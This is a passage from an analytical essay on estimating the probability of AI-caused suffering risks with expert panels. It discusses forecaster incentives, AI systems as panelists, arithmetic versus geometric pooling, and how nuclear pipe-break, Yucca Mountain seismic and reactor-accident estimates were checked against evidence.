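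Karger and colleagues tested ways of rewarding forecasters on questions that would have answers within a month, about subjects such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for being close to the truth, another for being close to a panel of superforecasters, and the third only by lottery. The first two groups' best estimates were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the lottery group's. When the researchers scored all five percentiles that people had given, the group rewarded for being close to the truth did slightly better than the group rewarded for being close to the superforecasters.

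So people can try to match other forecasters and still give accurate answers, at least when evidence about the truth is easy to find. With s-risks, however, a whole field may share the same mistake. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 1 percent but expects the other team's median to be 0.01 percent. She earns the most by answering 0.01 percent. If everyone on both teams reasons this way, they will give similar answers that don't reflect what they believe.

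For the same reason, forecasters may leave out information that only they have. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 percent chance of finding some obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent, so a forecaster can safely use it. An s-risk panel might have only five people on each team. That chance would then be 59 percent, and a forecaster who wanted the prize would often do better to ignore the fact.

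In the persuasion tournament, the people who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction. They may have been better at judging evidence in general, or only at judging what other people think.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such scores a "silver standard" and recommend treating them with caution. They propose asking two questions each time, one about the event and one about the other team's forecast. An s-risk panel could do the same and pay prizes only for predicting the other team's forecast, so that experts could state unpopular beliefs about the event without losing money.

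### AI systems as panelists

Cooke's rules allow an "expert" to be software, and AI systems have recently become strong forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a system run by the forecasting platform Metaculus ranked 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, where bots compete alongside people. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 most active participants, which is below the middle.

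Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by 20 points, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. Their lead had shown no clear trend over the four quarters up to that point.

Results from ForecastBench, which also scores people and AI systems on future events, suggest that AI systems have since caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares current systems with superforecasters who last answered in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this two-year gap, although the company has an interest in the superforecasters' reputation. *The copier line* points out that 442 of the benchmark's 527 entrants did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably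 beat it. A system that forecasts well by starting from a market price would lack that help on s-risks, which have no meaningful market price.

AI systems would still be useful to a panel. They can answer hundreds of seed questions without tiring, which would avoid the problem of judging an expert on only ten. An interviewer can also ask fresh copies of a system the same question in many formats and see how much the answer changes, without memory of earlier answers interfering. The seed questions would have to concern future events or unpublished data, because a system may have learned published answers during training.

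Some precedent exists for presenting AI and expert forecasts together. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives the forecasts and reasoning of three AI forecasting services, along with the median expert forecasts for six events.

Giving AI systems a vote is riskier. Systems that learned from much the same text may share the same errors, so ten of them could add little more independent information than one panelist. The companies that build them also have a stake in how dangerous AI appears, and training could affect the systems' answers on that subject without affecting their forecasts of oil prices. Under the classical model, one very well-calibrated system could receive all the weight, making its estimate the panel's estimate. A panel should report the AI systems' answers separately and have its human evaluators criticize the systems' arguments.

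### Skill at 20 percent and skill at one in a million

For both people and AI systems, skill at forecasting events with a 20 percent probability does not establish skill at forecasting one-in-a-million events. If a forecaster gives 20 percent to each of 100 unrelated events, about 20 should happen, so a serious bias will soon show.

Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unlikely events a probability of one in 1,000, another gives each one in a million, and none of them happens. The chance of seeing no events was 90 percent by the first forecaster's probabilities and almost 100 percent by the second's. The result is therefore only 1.1 times as likely under the second set of forecasts, although the two sets differ by a factor of 1,000. A panel would need about 3,000 independent questions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one event if each had a probability of one in 1,000, and about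 three million if each had a probability of one in a million.

The classical model doesn't avoid this problem. It tests how often the true answer falls below an expert's 5th percentile or above the 95th, each of which the expert expects to happen one time in 20. Cooke deliberately chose an information score that depends little on the extremes, because expert judgment provides little information about them.

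Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest training forecasters in simulated worlds, where they can practice with probabilities below 1 percent. A panel could also use such worlds to test experts, by running a simulated economy or epidemic ten million times, counting how often it collapses, and asking the experts to estimate that frequency from a description of the rules. The test would identify people who can't tell one in 1,000 from one in a million. The results would be much weaker evidence of how well experts can estimate the probability of s-risks, because for s-risks they have to work out the rules themselves.

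## Combining experts who differ by orders of magnitude

Suppose five experts have defined the event, checked their answers for contradictions and written down their reasons, but still disagree about the probability that AI will cause more than 10^12 person-years of severe suffering before 2100. Their answers, invented for this example, are 10^-2, 10^-4, 10^-5, 10^-6 and 10^-8. Pooling combines these into a single probability, which can be 10^-5 or about 200 times higher, depending only on the formula.

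### Pooling formulas

The arithmetic mean of *n* probabilities is their sum divided by *n*:

A = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

For this panel it is 0.01011101 / 5, or about 2 × 10^-3. The geometric mean is the *n*th root of their product:

G = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean of powers of ten is 10 raised to the average of their exponents. The average of −2, −4, −5, −6 and −8 is −5, so the geometric mean is 10^-5. The median, or middle answer, is also 10^-5.

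Some analysts prefer to pool odds. An event with probability *p* has odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.8 has odds of 4. The analyst takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds, *O*, and converts it to a probability with *O* / (1 + *O*). The odds of a very unlikely event are almost the same as its probability, so this method also gives 10^-5 here.

Removing or changing one answer shows how much each formula depends on the extremes:

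| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five experts | 2.0 × 10^-3 | 1.0 × 10^-5 | 10^-5 |
| Without the 10^-2 answer | 2.8 × 10^-5 | 1.8 × 10^-6 | Between 10^-6 and 10^-5 |
| Without the 10^-8 answer | 2.5 × 10^-3 | 5.6 × 10^-5 | Between 10^-5 and 10^-4 |
| With 10^-8 changed to 10^-20 | 2.0 × 10^-3 | 4.0 × 10^-8 | 10^-5 |

The highest answer contributes 99 percent of the arithmetic mean, while the lowest has almost no effect on it. The geometric mean is less sensitive to one high answer, but one low answer can lower it greatly, and a single zero makes it zero whatever the other answers are. Seven people in the 2022 persuasion tournament gave exactly zero for extinction caused by AI.

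Experts on pipe breaks or volcanoes usually give a range of possible frequencies, so a panel has to pool whole distributions. One method is to average the experts' medians, then their 95th percentiles, and so on. Another is to form a mixture. If Fᵢ(x) is the probability that expert *i* gives to the true frequency being *x* or less, the mixture is

F(x) = (F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + Fₙ(x)) / n

The mean of the mixture is the arithmetic mean of the experts' means.

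These methods can give very different ranges. Suppose one expert is 90 percent sure that a frequency lies between 10^-9 and 10^-7, and another is 90 percent sure that it lies between 10^-5 and 10^-3. Taking the geometric means of the two lower ends and the two upper ends gives a range from 10^-7 to 10^-5. If both distributions are lognormal, each expert thinks there is about a 5 percent chance that the truth lies in that range. An equal-weight mixture of the two distributions has two humps, one around each expert's estimate, and its 90 percent range runs from about 2 × 10^-9 to 6 × 10^-4.

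The choice matters much less when experts roughly agree. In the 1996 Yucca Mountain study, where the ten experts' means differed by a factor of 20, the expert with the highest mean contributed about 22 percent of the combined mean.

### What pooling did to the pipe-break estimates

The NRC's pipe-break panel disagreed far more than that. The NRC calculated a median and a mean for each panelist, then took the geometric mean of the medians and the geometric mean of the means. For the largest break in a pressurized-water reactor, which would lose more than 500,000 gallons of water a minute, the pooled median was 1.2 × 10^-9 per year and the pooled mean was 2.9 × 10^-8, or about one in 34 million.

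Nine of the twelve panelists gave totals for this type of reactor. For the smallest breaks, the highest median was only eight times the lowest, because steam generator tubes had ruptured several times, which gave everyone some data. For the largest break, the medians differed by about seven orders of magnitude. One panelist's 95th percentile was below everyone else's 5th percentile, and another's median was above everyone else's 95th percentile. Without those two, the medians differed by a factor of 100.

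The NRC also pooled the panelists' means arithmetically. Before any correction for overconfidence, the arithmetic results exceeded the geometric ones by these factors:

| Leak larger than (gallons per minute) | Boiling-water reactors | Pressurized-water reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,500 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| 5,000 | 14 | 5.2 |
| 25,000 | 41 | 6.3 |
| 100,000 | 4.5 | 11 |
| 500,000 | 8.6 | 26 |

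One panelist, labeled C in the study, was responsible for the factors of 14 and 41. C thought that corrosion cracking in the large recirculation pipes of boiling-water reactors would cause a large break almost as often as a small one. For leaks above 25,000 gallons per minute, C's estimate was about 100 times higher than the other panelists' estimates.

C also contributed to the factors of 11 and 26 for pressurized-water reactors, though for a different reason. C's medians for those breaks were close to everyone else's, but C was so uncertain that the means were much higher. An expert can therefore dominate an arithmetic mean just by giving a very wide range.

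After the overconfidence correction, the three pooling methods gave these annual frequencies for the largest break in a pressurized-water reactor:

| Method | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of each column | 3.5 × 10^-11 | 1.2 × 10^-9 | 2.9 × 10^-8 | 8.1 × 10^-8 |
| Arithmetic mean of each column | 5.9 × 10^-9 | 1.5 × 10^-7 | 1.5 × 10^-6 | 5.2 × 10^-6 |
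| Mixture | 3.0 × 10^-14 | 1.7 × 10^-9 | 1.5 × 10^-6 | 2.5 × 10^-6 |

The arithmetic mean of the panelists' means is about 50 times their geometric mean. The mixture's mean equals the arithmetic mean, but its median is close to the geometric mean, and its 90 percent range covers almost eight orders of magnitude.

These differences could affect what regulators require, since the NRC staff started from a break expected once in 100,000 years. For boiling-water reactors, the pooled mean falls to that frequency at a hole between about 3 and 7 inches wide with geometric pooling, and between 7 and 18 inches wide with arithmetic pooling.

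The results depended more on the pooling method than on any other choice in the analysis. The overconfidence correction that the NRC adopted at most doubled the pooled means. Pooling the estimates for pipes and for other components separately, then adding them, usually changed the results by less than a factor of two.

### Why the NRC recommended no single set of numbers

The NRC used geometric means for its main results because it wanted an estimate near the middle of the panel. It assumed that the panelists' estimates, as a group, were not systematically too high or too low. It compared its questions to general-knowledge questions, on which a group's middle answer is often surprisingly accurate, and found the same pattern in its training exercise on men's health.

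The comparison is weaker than it looks because averaging cancels errors only when some estimates are too high and others too low, and the pipe experts had studied the same operating records and similar computer models. If all of them had missed the same kind of corrosion, no formula for combining their estimates would have corrected the result. The assumption that experts' errors will cancel is even harder to defend for s-risks, because so few people study them and most have read the same papers.

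*Public Workshop on "Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process"* (Greene, 2005) records the staff's explanation that geometric means kept one extremely high or low answer from dominating the result. Geometric means limited the influence of high answers well, but were less effective with low ones. For the largest break in a boiling-water reactor, two panelists' means were about 100 times lower than the rest and pulled the geometric mean down to about a fifth of the median.

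Brothers (2005), an outside reviewer, noted the same asymmetry in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*. Brothers took five estimates close to one in a million and added a sixth about 100 times higher. This raised the arithmetic mean to 1.75 × 10^-5 but the geometric mean only to 2.25 × 10^-6. When the sixth estimate was instead 100 times lower, the arithmetic mean stayed closer to the majority than the geometric mean did. Brothers preferred the geometric mean for this study because most of its outliers were high.

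He also argued that the lower figure would avoid needless costs if the outlier was an anomaly. But the panel did not know whether C's estimate was an anomaly. If C was right about the cracking, the geometric mean saved money by understating a real danger.

Greene's memo describes pooling as apparently the most controversial part of the study. The NRC declined to recommend one set of numbers for every purpose because the methods gave such different results and the best choice depended on the numbers' intended use. Its advisory committee on reactor safety criticized the lack of a firm recommendation. According to Greene, the staff replied that they could not make one without knowing the details of each use.

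That position is reasonable, because an engineer who wants to know what a typical specialist believes needs a different summary from a regulator comparing total risk with a legal limit. But it also lets a user with a stake in the answer choose the most convenient figure. An s-risk panel could prevent this by stating which pooling method it will use for each purpose before anyone sees the estimates.

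### The ground-motion expert and the problem of outliers

Seismologists faced this problem in the Livermore study of the 1980s, which produced a much higher mean hazard than a rival study. One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts chose a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others did. This raised the mean hazard considerably but affected the median much less, as the 10^-2 answer does on the invented s-risk panel. The Livermore team also calculated results without that expert.

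Budnitz and colleagues warned that in some earlier studies, one expert's indefensibly high estimate had swamped everyone else's and produced a figure that nobody, including that expert, believed represented the field. But they did not want analysts to discard an expert just for disagreeing. They defined an outlier as someone whose interpretation is far from the rest of the panel's and who cannot support it with solid data or reasoning.

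Budnitz and colleagues give the example of an expert who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the level of total destruction, could occur throughout the northwestern United States. Equal weighting on a panel of five would give this view a weight of 1/5. If only one specialist in a hundred held it, they thought a weight of 1/100 would represent the field better, but they wanted the expert to have every chance to defend the view first.

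They considered equal weights appropriate only if the experts are equally credible, the panel is a fair sample of the wider field, and the experts either rely on independent evidence, which is nearly impossible, or depend on shared evidence to the same degree. Workshops in which everyone examines the same data are partly meant to create these conditions.

Suppose the s-risk panel gave its highest answer a weight of one in 100 and divided the rest equally among the other four. The arithmetic mean would fall from 2 × 10^-3 to about 1.3 × 10^-4. But someone would have to decide who belongs to the field, and counting every machine-learning researcher could justify almost any weight. The NRC's later standard of technically defensible interpretations avoids that problem because it depends only on whether the expert's reasons are sound.

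Numerical weights are sometimes too crude. Budnitz and colleagues describe two experts who disagree about whether a piece of evidence is relevant. The integrator concludes that the evidence probably doesn't apply at very low values but might at moderate ones. The integrator can then draw a new curve that follows one expert's curve more closely at some values than at others, and publish it with both original curves and the reasons for the change.

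### Why decisions about losses need the arithmetic mean

Someone deciding whether to pay for a precaution needs the expected loss, which is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. If the five s-risk experts are equally likely to be right, the correct probability is the arithmetic mean of their estimates.

If there are five million possible futures and each expert's probability is correct in one million of them, the disaster happens in about 10,000 + 100 + 10 + 1 futures, or roughly one in 500. The geometric mean of the experts' probabilities gives only 50 disasters in the five million futures. A government that used the geometric mean to set a prevention budget would spend about a 200th of what the expected loss justifies.

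The weak point is the assumption that all five are equally likely to be right. A decision maker who doubts the expert with the highest estimate can give her less weight and explain why. Switching to a geometric mean reduces her influence without giving a reason. It also lowers the result more than leaving her out would, since the arithmetic mean of the other four is 2.8 × 10^-5, nearly three times the geometric mean of all five.

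### How geometric pooling breaks the rules of probability

Suppose two people are about to watch two coins being tossed. One thinks both coins are fair, and the other thinks each lands heads 90 percent of the time.

| Result | First person | Second person | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heads | 25% | 1% | 5% | 13% |
| One head | 50% | 18% | 30% | 34% |
| Two heads | 25% | 81% | 45% | 53% |
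| Total | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

One of these results must occur, but the geometric means add up to only 80 percent. An analyst can divide each by 0.8 so that they total 100 percent, which gives "no heads" a probability of 6.25 percent. But if the analyst listed only two results, "no heads" and "at least one head," the same procedure would give "no heads" about 5.5 percent. The answer depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Pooling the odds of each result separately doesn't solve the problem, because the three pooled probabilities then add up to about 92 percent.

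Geometric pooling could badly distort a study that divides s-risks into routes. Suppose Fiona gives digital labor a probability of 10^-2 and threats between AI systems 10^-6, while Gus swaps the two numbers. Both put the total at about 1 percent. Geometric pooling gives each route 0.01 percent, so the routes add up to 0.02 percent, a fiftieth of either expert's total. Arithmetic pooling gives each route about 0.5 percent and keeps the total at about 1 percent.

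Taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds has an advantage when new evidence arrives. If every expert agrees that a discovery multiplies the odds of a disaster by ten, the geometric mean also rises exactly tenfold. With arithmetic pooling, the panel can get a slightly different answer depending on whether it updates before or after pooling, unless it also changes the experts' weights. For very small probabilities, this difference is minor compared with a 200-fold gap between methods.

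All of these averages stay within the range of the experts' answers, but sometimes the combined probability should fall outside it. Brothers discusses two weather forecasters who each give rain a 55 percent chance when the usual chance is 50 percent. If their evidence is independent, the combined probability is about 60 percent, and ten such forecasters would justify nearly 90 percent. S-risk researchers share too many sources for their estimates to be treated as independent.

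### The case against letting one person decide

The arithmetic mean follows the rules of probability, but on the invented panel it depends mostly on the highest estimate, and the other four experts add little. If the expert who gave that estimate changes it from 1 percent to 3 percent, the mean nearly triples. If the other four all raise theirs tenfold, the mean rises by only about 10 percent.

Small influences on her answer therefore matter a lot. She might write 1 percent on a percentage scale but give a much lower number if asked for a "1 in X" chance. An expert who wants governments to act could also exaggerate, knowing that a high answer will move the mean more than anyone else's. Brothers points out that analysts worry about one or two forceful people dominating a discussion, and should worry just as much about a formula that lets one or two outliers dominate the result.

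The median avoids both problems because no single expert can move it far. But it can also fail to reflect the views of a large minority. If three experts give one in a million and two give 10 percent, the median is one in a million and the arithmetic mean is 4 percent. A policymaker who heard only the median would not know that two of the five experts had put the probability 100,000 times higher.

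For decisions about preventing s-risks, the arithmetic mean is the better starting point, with weights that the panel can defend. The panel should also publish the median and each expert's share of the mean. If one expert contributes 99 percent of the mean, evaluators should examine that expert's reasons before working further on anyone else's estimate.

### Mean or percentile hazard

Earthquake engineers have a related dispute about which hazard curve to use after pooling the models. A logic tree produces many curves, and a designer can use their mean or a chosen percentile.

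In 2005 the seismologists Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued for using percentiles instead of the mean. They doubted that the weights on a logic tree's branches are true probabilities, since analysts often use them to express how much they prefer one model to another. For very rare shaking, a few extreme branches with small weights can largely determine the mean. A percentile lets a regulator state explicitly how confident it wants to be that a building's design is strong enough.

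In the same year, Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro defended the mean as the proper basis for decisions, arguing that it accounts for both the range of possible hazards and how likely each is. Choosing a percentile also requires a judgment that the hazard study can't supply. On the invented s-risk panel with equal weights, the 50th percentile is 10^-5 and the 90th is 10^-2, so a regulator could raise the result by a factor of 1,000 just by asking for more confidence.

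The NRC's 1997 guidance for new nuclear sites relied on median hazard, which differed less between the Livermore study and a competing study than mean hazard did. Its 2007 guidance used the mean.

Abrahamson and Bommer's objection is especially serious for s-risks. If an evaluator gives a theory of digital suffering a weight of 0.1 just to look thorough, and that theory makes an s-risk likely, that weight could determine the mean. Interviewers should therefore ask whether the evaluator would bet on the theory at those odds, and the panel should use the mean only if evaluators stand by their weights when asked.

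### Publishing every expert's estimate

Publishing each expert's estimate lets readers pool the estimates by another method. The NRC listed its panelists by name but identified their estimates only by letter. Its graphs show each person's median and 90 percent range, so a reader can see that two people account for most of the disagreement about the largest break in a pressurized-water reactor, which the pooled figures alone would not reveal. The Yucca Mountain study attached the experts' names to their estimates, so readers could also connect each number with the scientist's published work.

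Advocates on opposing sides can misuse such a list by quoting only the 10^-2 as an expert warning or only the 10^-8. A panel can make selective quotation harder by printing the individual answers and the pooled results in one table, but it can't prevent it.

Publishing the experts' reasons can also narrow the range of estimates the panel has to pool. Suppose the expert who gave 10^-2 thinks there is a 50 percent chance that digital workers can suffer, and a 2 percent chance of an s-risk if they can. The expert who gave 10^-8 thinks there is a one in a million chance that digital workers can suffer, and a 1 percent chance of an s-risk if they can. The experts' totals differ by a factor of a million, but they nearly agree about what companies and governments would do. If the panel separately reports the chance of an s-risk given that digital workers can suffer, it has to pool only 2 percent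 and 1 percent for that case.

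## Auditing the result against evidence

Pooling combines a panel's estimates into one curve but doesn't show whether the curve is right. Peer reviewers who follow a study can catch bad reasoning, but they have usually seen the same evidence as the panel. An outside check must compare something the panel's figures imply with what can be observed. Even an estimate for an event expected once in a hundred million years can have testable implications, for example about how often smaller events should already have happened or how much shaking a rock must have survived.

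### Counting the small breaks

Nobody has seen a medium or large loss-of-coolant accident, but leaks of just over 100 gallons a minute are common enough to count. The NRC compared its panel's estimates for these small breaks with American operating records up to December 2006:

| Type of reactor and failure | Panel's mean per year | Frequency from records per year | Events | Reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
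| Boiling-water, all | 6.5 × 10^-4 | 5.5 × 10^-4 | 0 | 1,023 |
| Pressurized-water, all | 7.3 × 10^-3 | 3.6 × 10^-3 | 9 | 1,986 |
| Pressurized-water, steam generator tubes | 3.7 × 10^-3 | 3.2 × 10^-3 | 8 | 1,986 |
| Pressurized-water, everything else | 1.9 × 10^-3 | 4.0 × 10^-4 | 1 | 1,986 |

The NRC had to estimate an event frequency for boiling-water reactors from a record of zero events. It used 0.7 events, because a process that produces 0.7 events on average has about an even chance of producing none. It then divided this by 1,023 reactor-years and allowed for the time reactors spend shut down.

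The result is only weak evidence for the panel's figure, even though the two look close. If the figure was right, the chance of seeing no small break was about 44 percent. That chance would have been 92 percent if the true frequency was ten times lower, and about one in 4,000 if it was ten times higher. So the panel almost certainly didn't underestimate the frequency of small breaks tenfold, but it could easily have overestimated it.

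For pressurized-water reactors, the panel's total was twice the observed frequency. The estimates for steam generator tubes nearly matched the record, but those for other parts were about five times too high if the record is a fair guide. The record for those other parts is one failed instrument fitting at the Oconee plant in 1991. With a single event, the 95 percent upper limit on the frequency is 1.9 × 10^-3, the same as the panel's estimate, so the NRC found no statistically significant conflict. Counting a 1986 pipe break at the Catawba plant, which leaked only about 80 gallons a minute, would have doubled the observed frequency for these parts.

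The panelists' estimates were above the record because they thought a form of corrosion cracking was making small pipes and nozzles more likely to fail than in the past. A mismatch can therefore mean that experts are wrong, or that they know about a change too recent to affect the counts.

Most panelists had started from operating records, so a match with those records partly reflects that they used them. A match also provides little evidence about the frequency of the largest break in a pressurized-water reactor, which the panel considered about 250,000 times rarer than a small one.

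### Twenty years of cracks and repairs

For large breaks, analysts can count precursors, which are lesser events on the path to a disaster, such as cracks and leaks before a pipe breaks. In February 2025, the NRC released a new study of the panel's figures because it was again considering a rule based on them. In *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*, Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025) added plant data from 2005 to mid-2024. They estimated that breaks above 25,000 gallons a minute were at least ten times less frequent than the panel had estimated in 2004.

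They credit repairs and inspections for the drop. Operators had replaced vulnerable alloys, reinforced welds, changed the chemistry of the cooling water and inspected pipes more often. At American boiling-water reactors, recorded precursors in larger pipes fell from 648 in the years up to 2004 to 28 since then. The lower figures therefore don't show that the panel was wrong about the reactors of 2004.

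The new study is also only partly independent of the panel. Let *r* be the yearly rate of precursors and *c* the chance that a precursor becomes a large break. The frequency of large breaks is *r* × *c*, but nobody can measure *c* directly because no large break has happened. Sallaberry and colleagues "reverse-engineered" it by dividing the panel's break frequency by the precursor rate known in 2004. In simplified form, their new estimate is

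new frequency = new *r* × (panel's frequency / old *r*)

The new estimate is the panel's figure, scaled by the change in precursors. If the panel had *c* wrong by a factor of 100, the new estimate contains the same error. Bengt Lydell, who co-wrote the new study, had also been on the panel, but leaving out his earlier figures changed the average *c* by at most 13 percent for the weld tested.

The new precursor rate also depends on what the analysts counted. For a weld where hot water leaves the reactor vessel, they counted one flaw through the full thickness of the metal in 7,163 weld-years up to 2004 and none in 3,371 weld-years afterward. Adding the two periods would lower the rate by about a third, but their statistical method lowered it by a factor of eleven. They left out partial cracks, although their list includes six at American plants between 2005 and 2009. Adding one partial crack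 from before 2005 raised the estimate by 84 percent.

Their worldwide data allow a more direct check on *c*, at least for small leaks. Operators recorded 1,422 cracks and minor leaks in pipes wider than six inches, and none became a leak of 100 gallons a minute. When something happens zero times in *n* chances, 3/*n* is an approximate 95 percent upper limit on its probability, because a process that produces three events on average has only a 5 percent chance of producing none. Here the limit is about one in 470. For small leaks, the average values of *c* that the study derived from the panel ranged from about one in 620 to one in 130, so the panel doesn't seem to have been too optimistic about them. The limit applies only to plants where operators find and repair most flaws, and it is almost no help in checking *c* for the largest breaks, which is a few in a million.

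Sallaberry and colleagues also simulated four welds with a computer program that calculates how cracks grow and when a pipe ruptures. These simulations don't use the panel's judgments about *c*, which makes them the most independent part of the study. For the weld at the reactor vessel, they simulated 5,000 cases in which a crack formed. None led to a loss-of-coolant accident when the simulations included operators responding to detectable leaks. Since fewer than 2 percent of such welds would crack in 80 years, the 5,000 cases represent about 286,000 welds.

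The upper limit from that run is about 1.75 × 10^-7 per year after 60 years of operation, which is consistent with the calculations the panel used as starting points. But the study's estimate for the largest break at that weld, based on operating records, is about 7.5 × 10^-11, and testing a figure that low would take more than 600 million simulated welds. For the other three welds, the simulations gave frequencies within or below the range of the panel's starting points. The simulations support the panel's account of how pipes fail, but they can't confirm its lowest estimates.

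### When the predicted shaking is stronger than the rock

The earthquake study for Yucca Mountain, completed in 1998, was the first to use the highest level of the SSHAC process. It involved several dozen scientists, engineers and analysts. Because the repository's rules covered events as rare as one in a hundred million per year, analysts later extended the hazard curve that far:

| Annual probability of stronger shaking | Peak acceleration | Peak velocity of the ground |
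|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 3 *g* | 3 meters per second |
| 10^-7 | 6 *g* | 6.5 meters per second |
| 10^-8 | 11 *g* | 13 meters per second |

*Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) reports that instruments have never recorded shaking as strong as the upper end of these figures, and that most qualified seismologists consider such shaking physically impossible. The extreme values came from probability distributions with no upper limit, which can describe ordinary earthquakes well but predict arbitrarily strong shaking at low enough probabilities.

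The Department of Energy paid for a five-year research program to find out how strongly the mountain could shake. One approach was to calculate the strongest seismic waves the rock could carry before it failed. *Physical limits on ground motion at Yucca Mountain* (2007) puts the maximum horizontal velocity at the repository at 3.6 meters per second, less than a third of the hazard study's figure for 10^-8.

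Researchers also looked for damage from past shaking. The volcanic rock contains cavities that formed as it cooled about 12 million years ago, and strong shaking would have cracked the rock around them. Hanks and colleagues found no sign of such cracking, so they think the ground has probably not moved faster than one or two meters per second since then.

Precariously balanced rocks on the mountainside provided a test at lower levels of shaking. Researchers calculated how much shaking would topple each rock and estimated how long it had stood there. They lowered the 1998 hazard curve until the rock had a 5 percent chance of surviving that long. For a stack of rocks called Tripod, 60,000 to 75,000 years old, this meant dividing the curve's frequencies by 22 to 27. A 5 percent chance of survival corresponds to three expected earthquakes strong enough to topple the stack, so the original curve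 implied 66 to 81 such earthquakes over Tripod's lifetime.

The rocks showed that the 1998 mean curve was probably too high even for shaking expected once in 10,000 years, where nobody would have called its predictions impossible. Hanks and colleagues attribute this mainly to ground-motion models that predicted stronger shaking than newer ones do. The weak point in this evidence is the rocks' ages. The coating on their surfaces shows only that they have been exposed for about 15,000 years. If they became precarious that recently, most of their conflict with the curve disappears.

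Balanced rocks near the San Andreas fault have also lowered hazard estimates, reducing the predicted strength of once-in-10,000-year shaking by 65 percent, according to the Global Earthquake Model's *‘Rock recorders’ reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for Los Angeles*.

The Yucca Mountain results show that a study can follow the most demanding version of the SSHAC process and still produce an impossible number, and that its experts might never discover the error by questioning one another. At the same site, the count of past eruptions had similarly ruled out the highest volcanic estimates. An upper limit needs a physical reason, and Hanks and colleagues reject cutting off every distribution at two or three standard deviations because they know of no analysis that justifies it.

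### Testing earthquake maps

National hazard maps cover thousands of places, so seismologists can test them without waiting thousands of years at one place. If a map gives the level of shaking that each place should exceed once in 475 years on average, about 10 percent of places should exceed their level in 50 years. The places aren't independent tests, though, because one large earthquake can shake hundreds of them.

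*Why Seismic Hazard Models Appear to Overpredict Historical Shaking Observations* reports that recent maps for California, Japan, Italy, Nepal and France appear to predict stronger shaking than people experienced. The historical evidence is mostly descriptions of damage, so researchers have to convert the maps' predicted accelerations into the scale used for those descriptions. An error in that conversion could make an accurate map appear to overpredict shaking.

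Critics of the maps more often complain that they miss the worst earthquakes. The 2011 earthquake off Tohoku, Japan, was much larger than the makers of the national map had anticipated, and the 2010 Haiti earthquake struck a fault that maps had marked as a low hazard. Defenders point out that a probabilistic map allows for unlikely events, so one surprise doesn't refute it. But they could say the same after every surprise, so a map's makers need to state in advance how many would count against it.

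Tests are also fairer when they use shaking recorded after the map was made, since nobody could have adjusted the map to fit it. Mak and Schorlemmer's *A comparison of USGS National Seismic Hazard Maps with observed ground motions* tests four versions of the US map against shaking since 2000, most of which the mapmakers could not have used. Eos' *Seismic Hazard Assessment* describes a worldwide model of earthquake rates that its makers submitted to an outside group for testing. An AI panel could also give its forecasts of lesser events to an organization with no stake in them to test.

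### How many reactor accidents have there been?

The nuclear industry's overall predictions can be tested in a similar way. Analysts estimate how often a reactor's core will suffer serious fuel damage, and the world's reactors have run for thousands of reactor-years. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or one in about 1,900 reactor-years. The makers of three newer designs had predicted rates between one in ten million and one in 1.4 million per reactor-year. Even at the highest of these rates, the expected number of accidents in 15,247 reactor-years would be about 0.01.

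This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the makers were describing new designs and the accidents happened at older ones. Raju replies that even exponential improvements in safety over time would not reconcile the makers' figures with the accident record. Their figures are therefore hard to believe for reactors in general, but we can't use the accident record to measure the safety of a new design that has almost no record of its own.

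*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports higher estimates for existing American plants, from about 4 × 10^-6 to 10^-4 per reactor-year. American light-water reactors had one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years. The chance of at least one accident in that time would have been 32 percent if every plant had a rate of 10^-4, and 1.5 percent if every plant had a rate of 4 × 10^-6. The record is therefore compatible with the upper part of the range but makes the lower end doubtful as an average across plants.

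The observed rate depends on which accidents and reactors an analyst includes:

| What the analyst counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors that ever supplied a power grid, including early experimental ones | 11 | 14,400 | 8 × 10^-4 |
| Commercial reactors with significant melting of fuel | 8 | 15,247 | 5 × 10^-4 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident instead of three | 6 | 15,247 | 4 × 10^-4 |
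| Only reactors in accidents at the top of the international severity scale | 4 | 14,500 | 3 × 10^-4 |
| Only boiling-water reactors with containments like those at Fukushima | 3 | 1,900 | 2 × 10^-3 |

Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because all three reactors contributed to the total years of operation. But one tsunami caused all three accidents, so they provide less information than three unrelated ones would. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* ranks accidents by cost instead of by the official scale and gets more than three times as many events to study.

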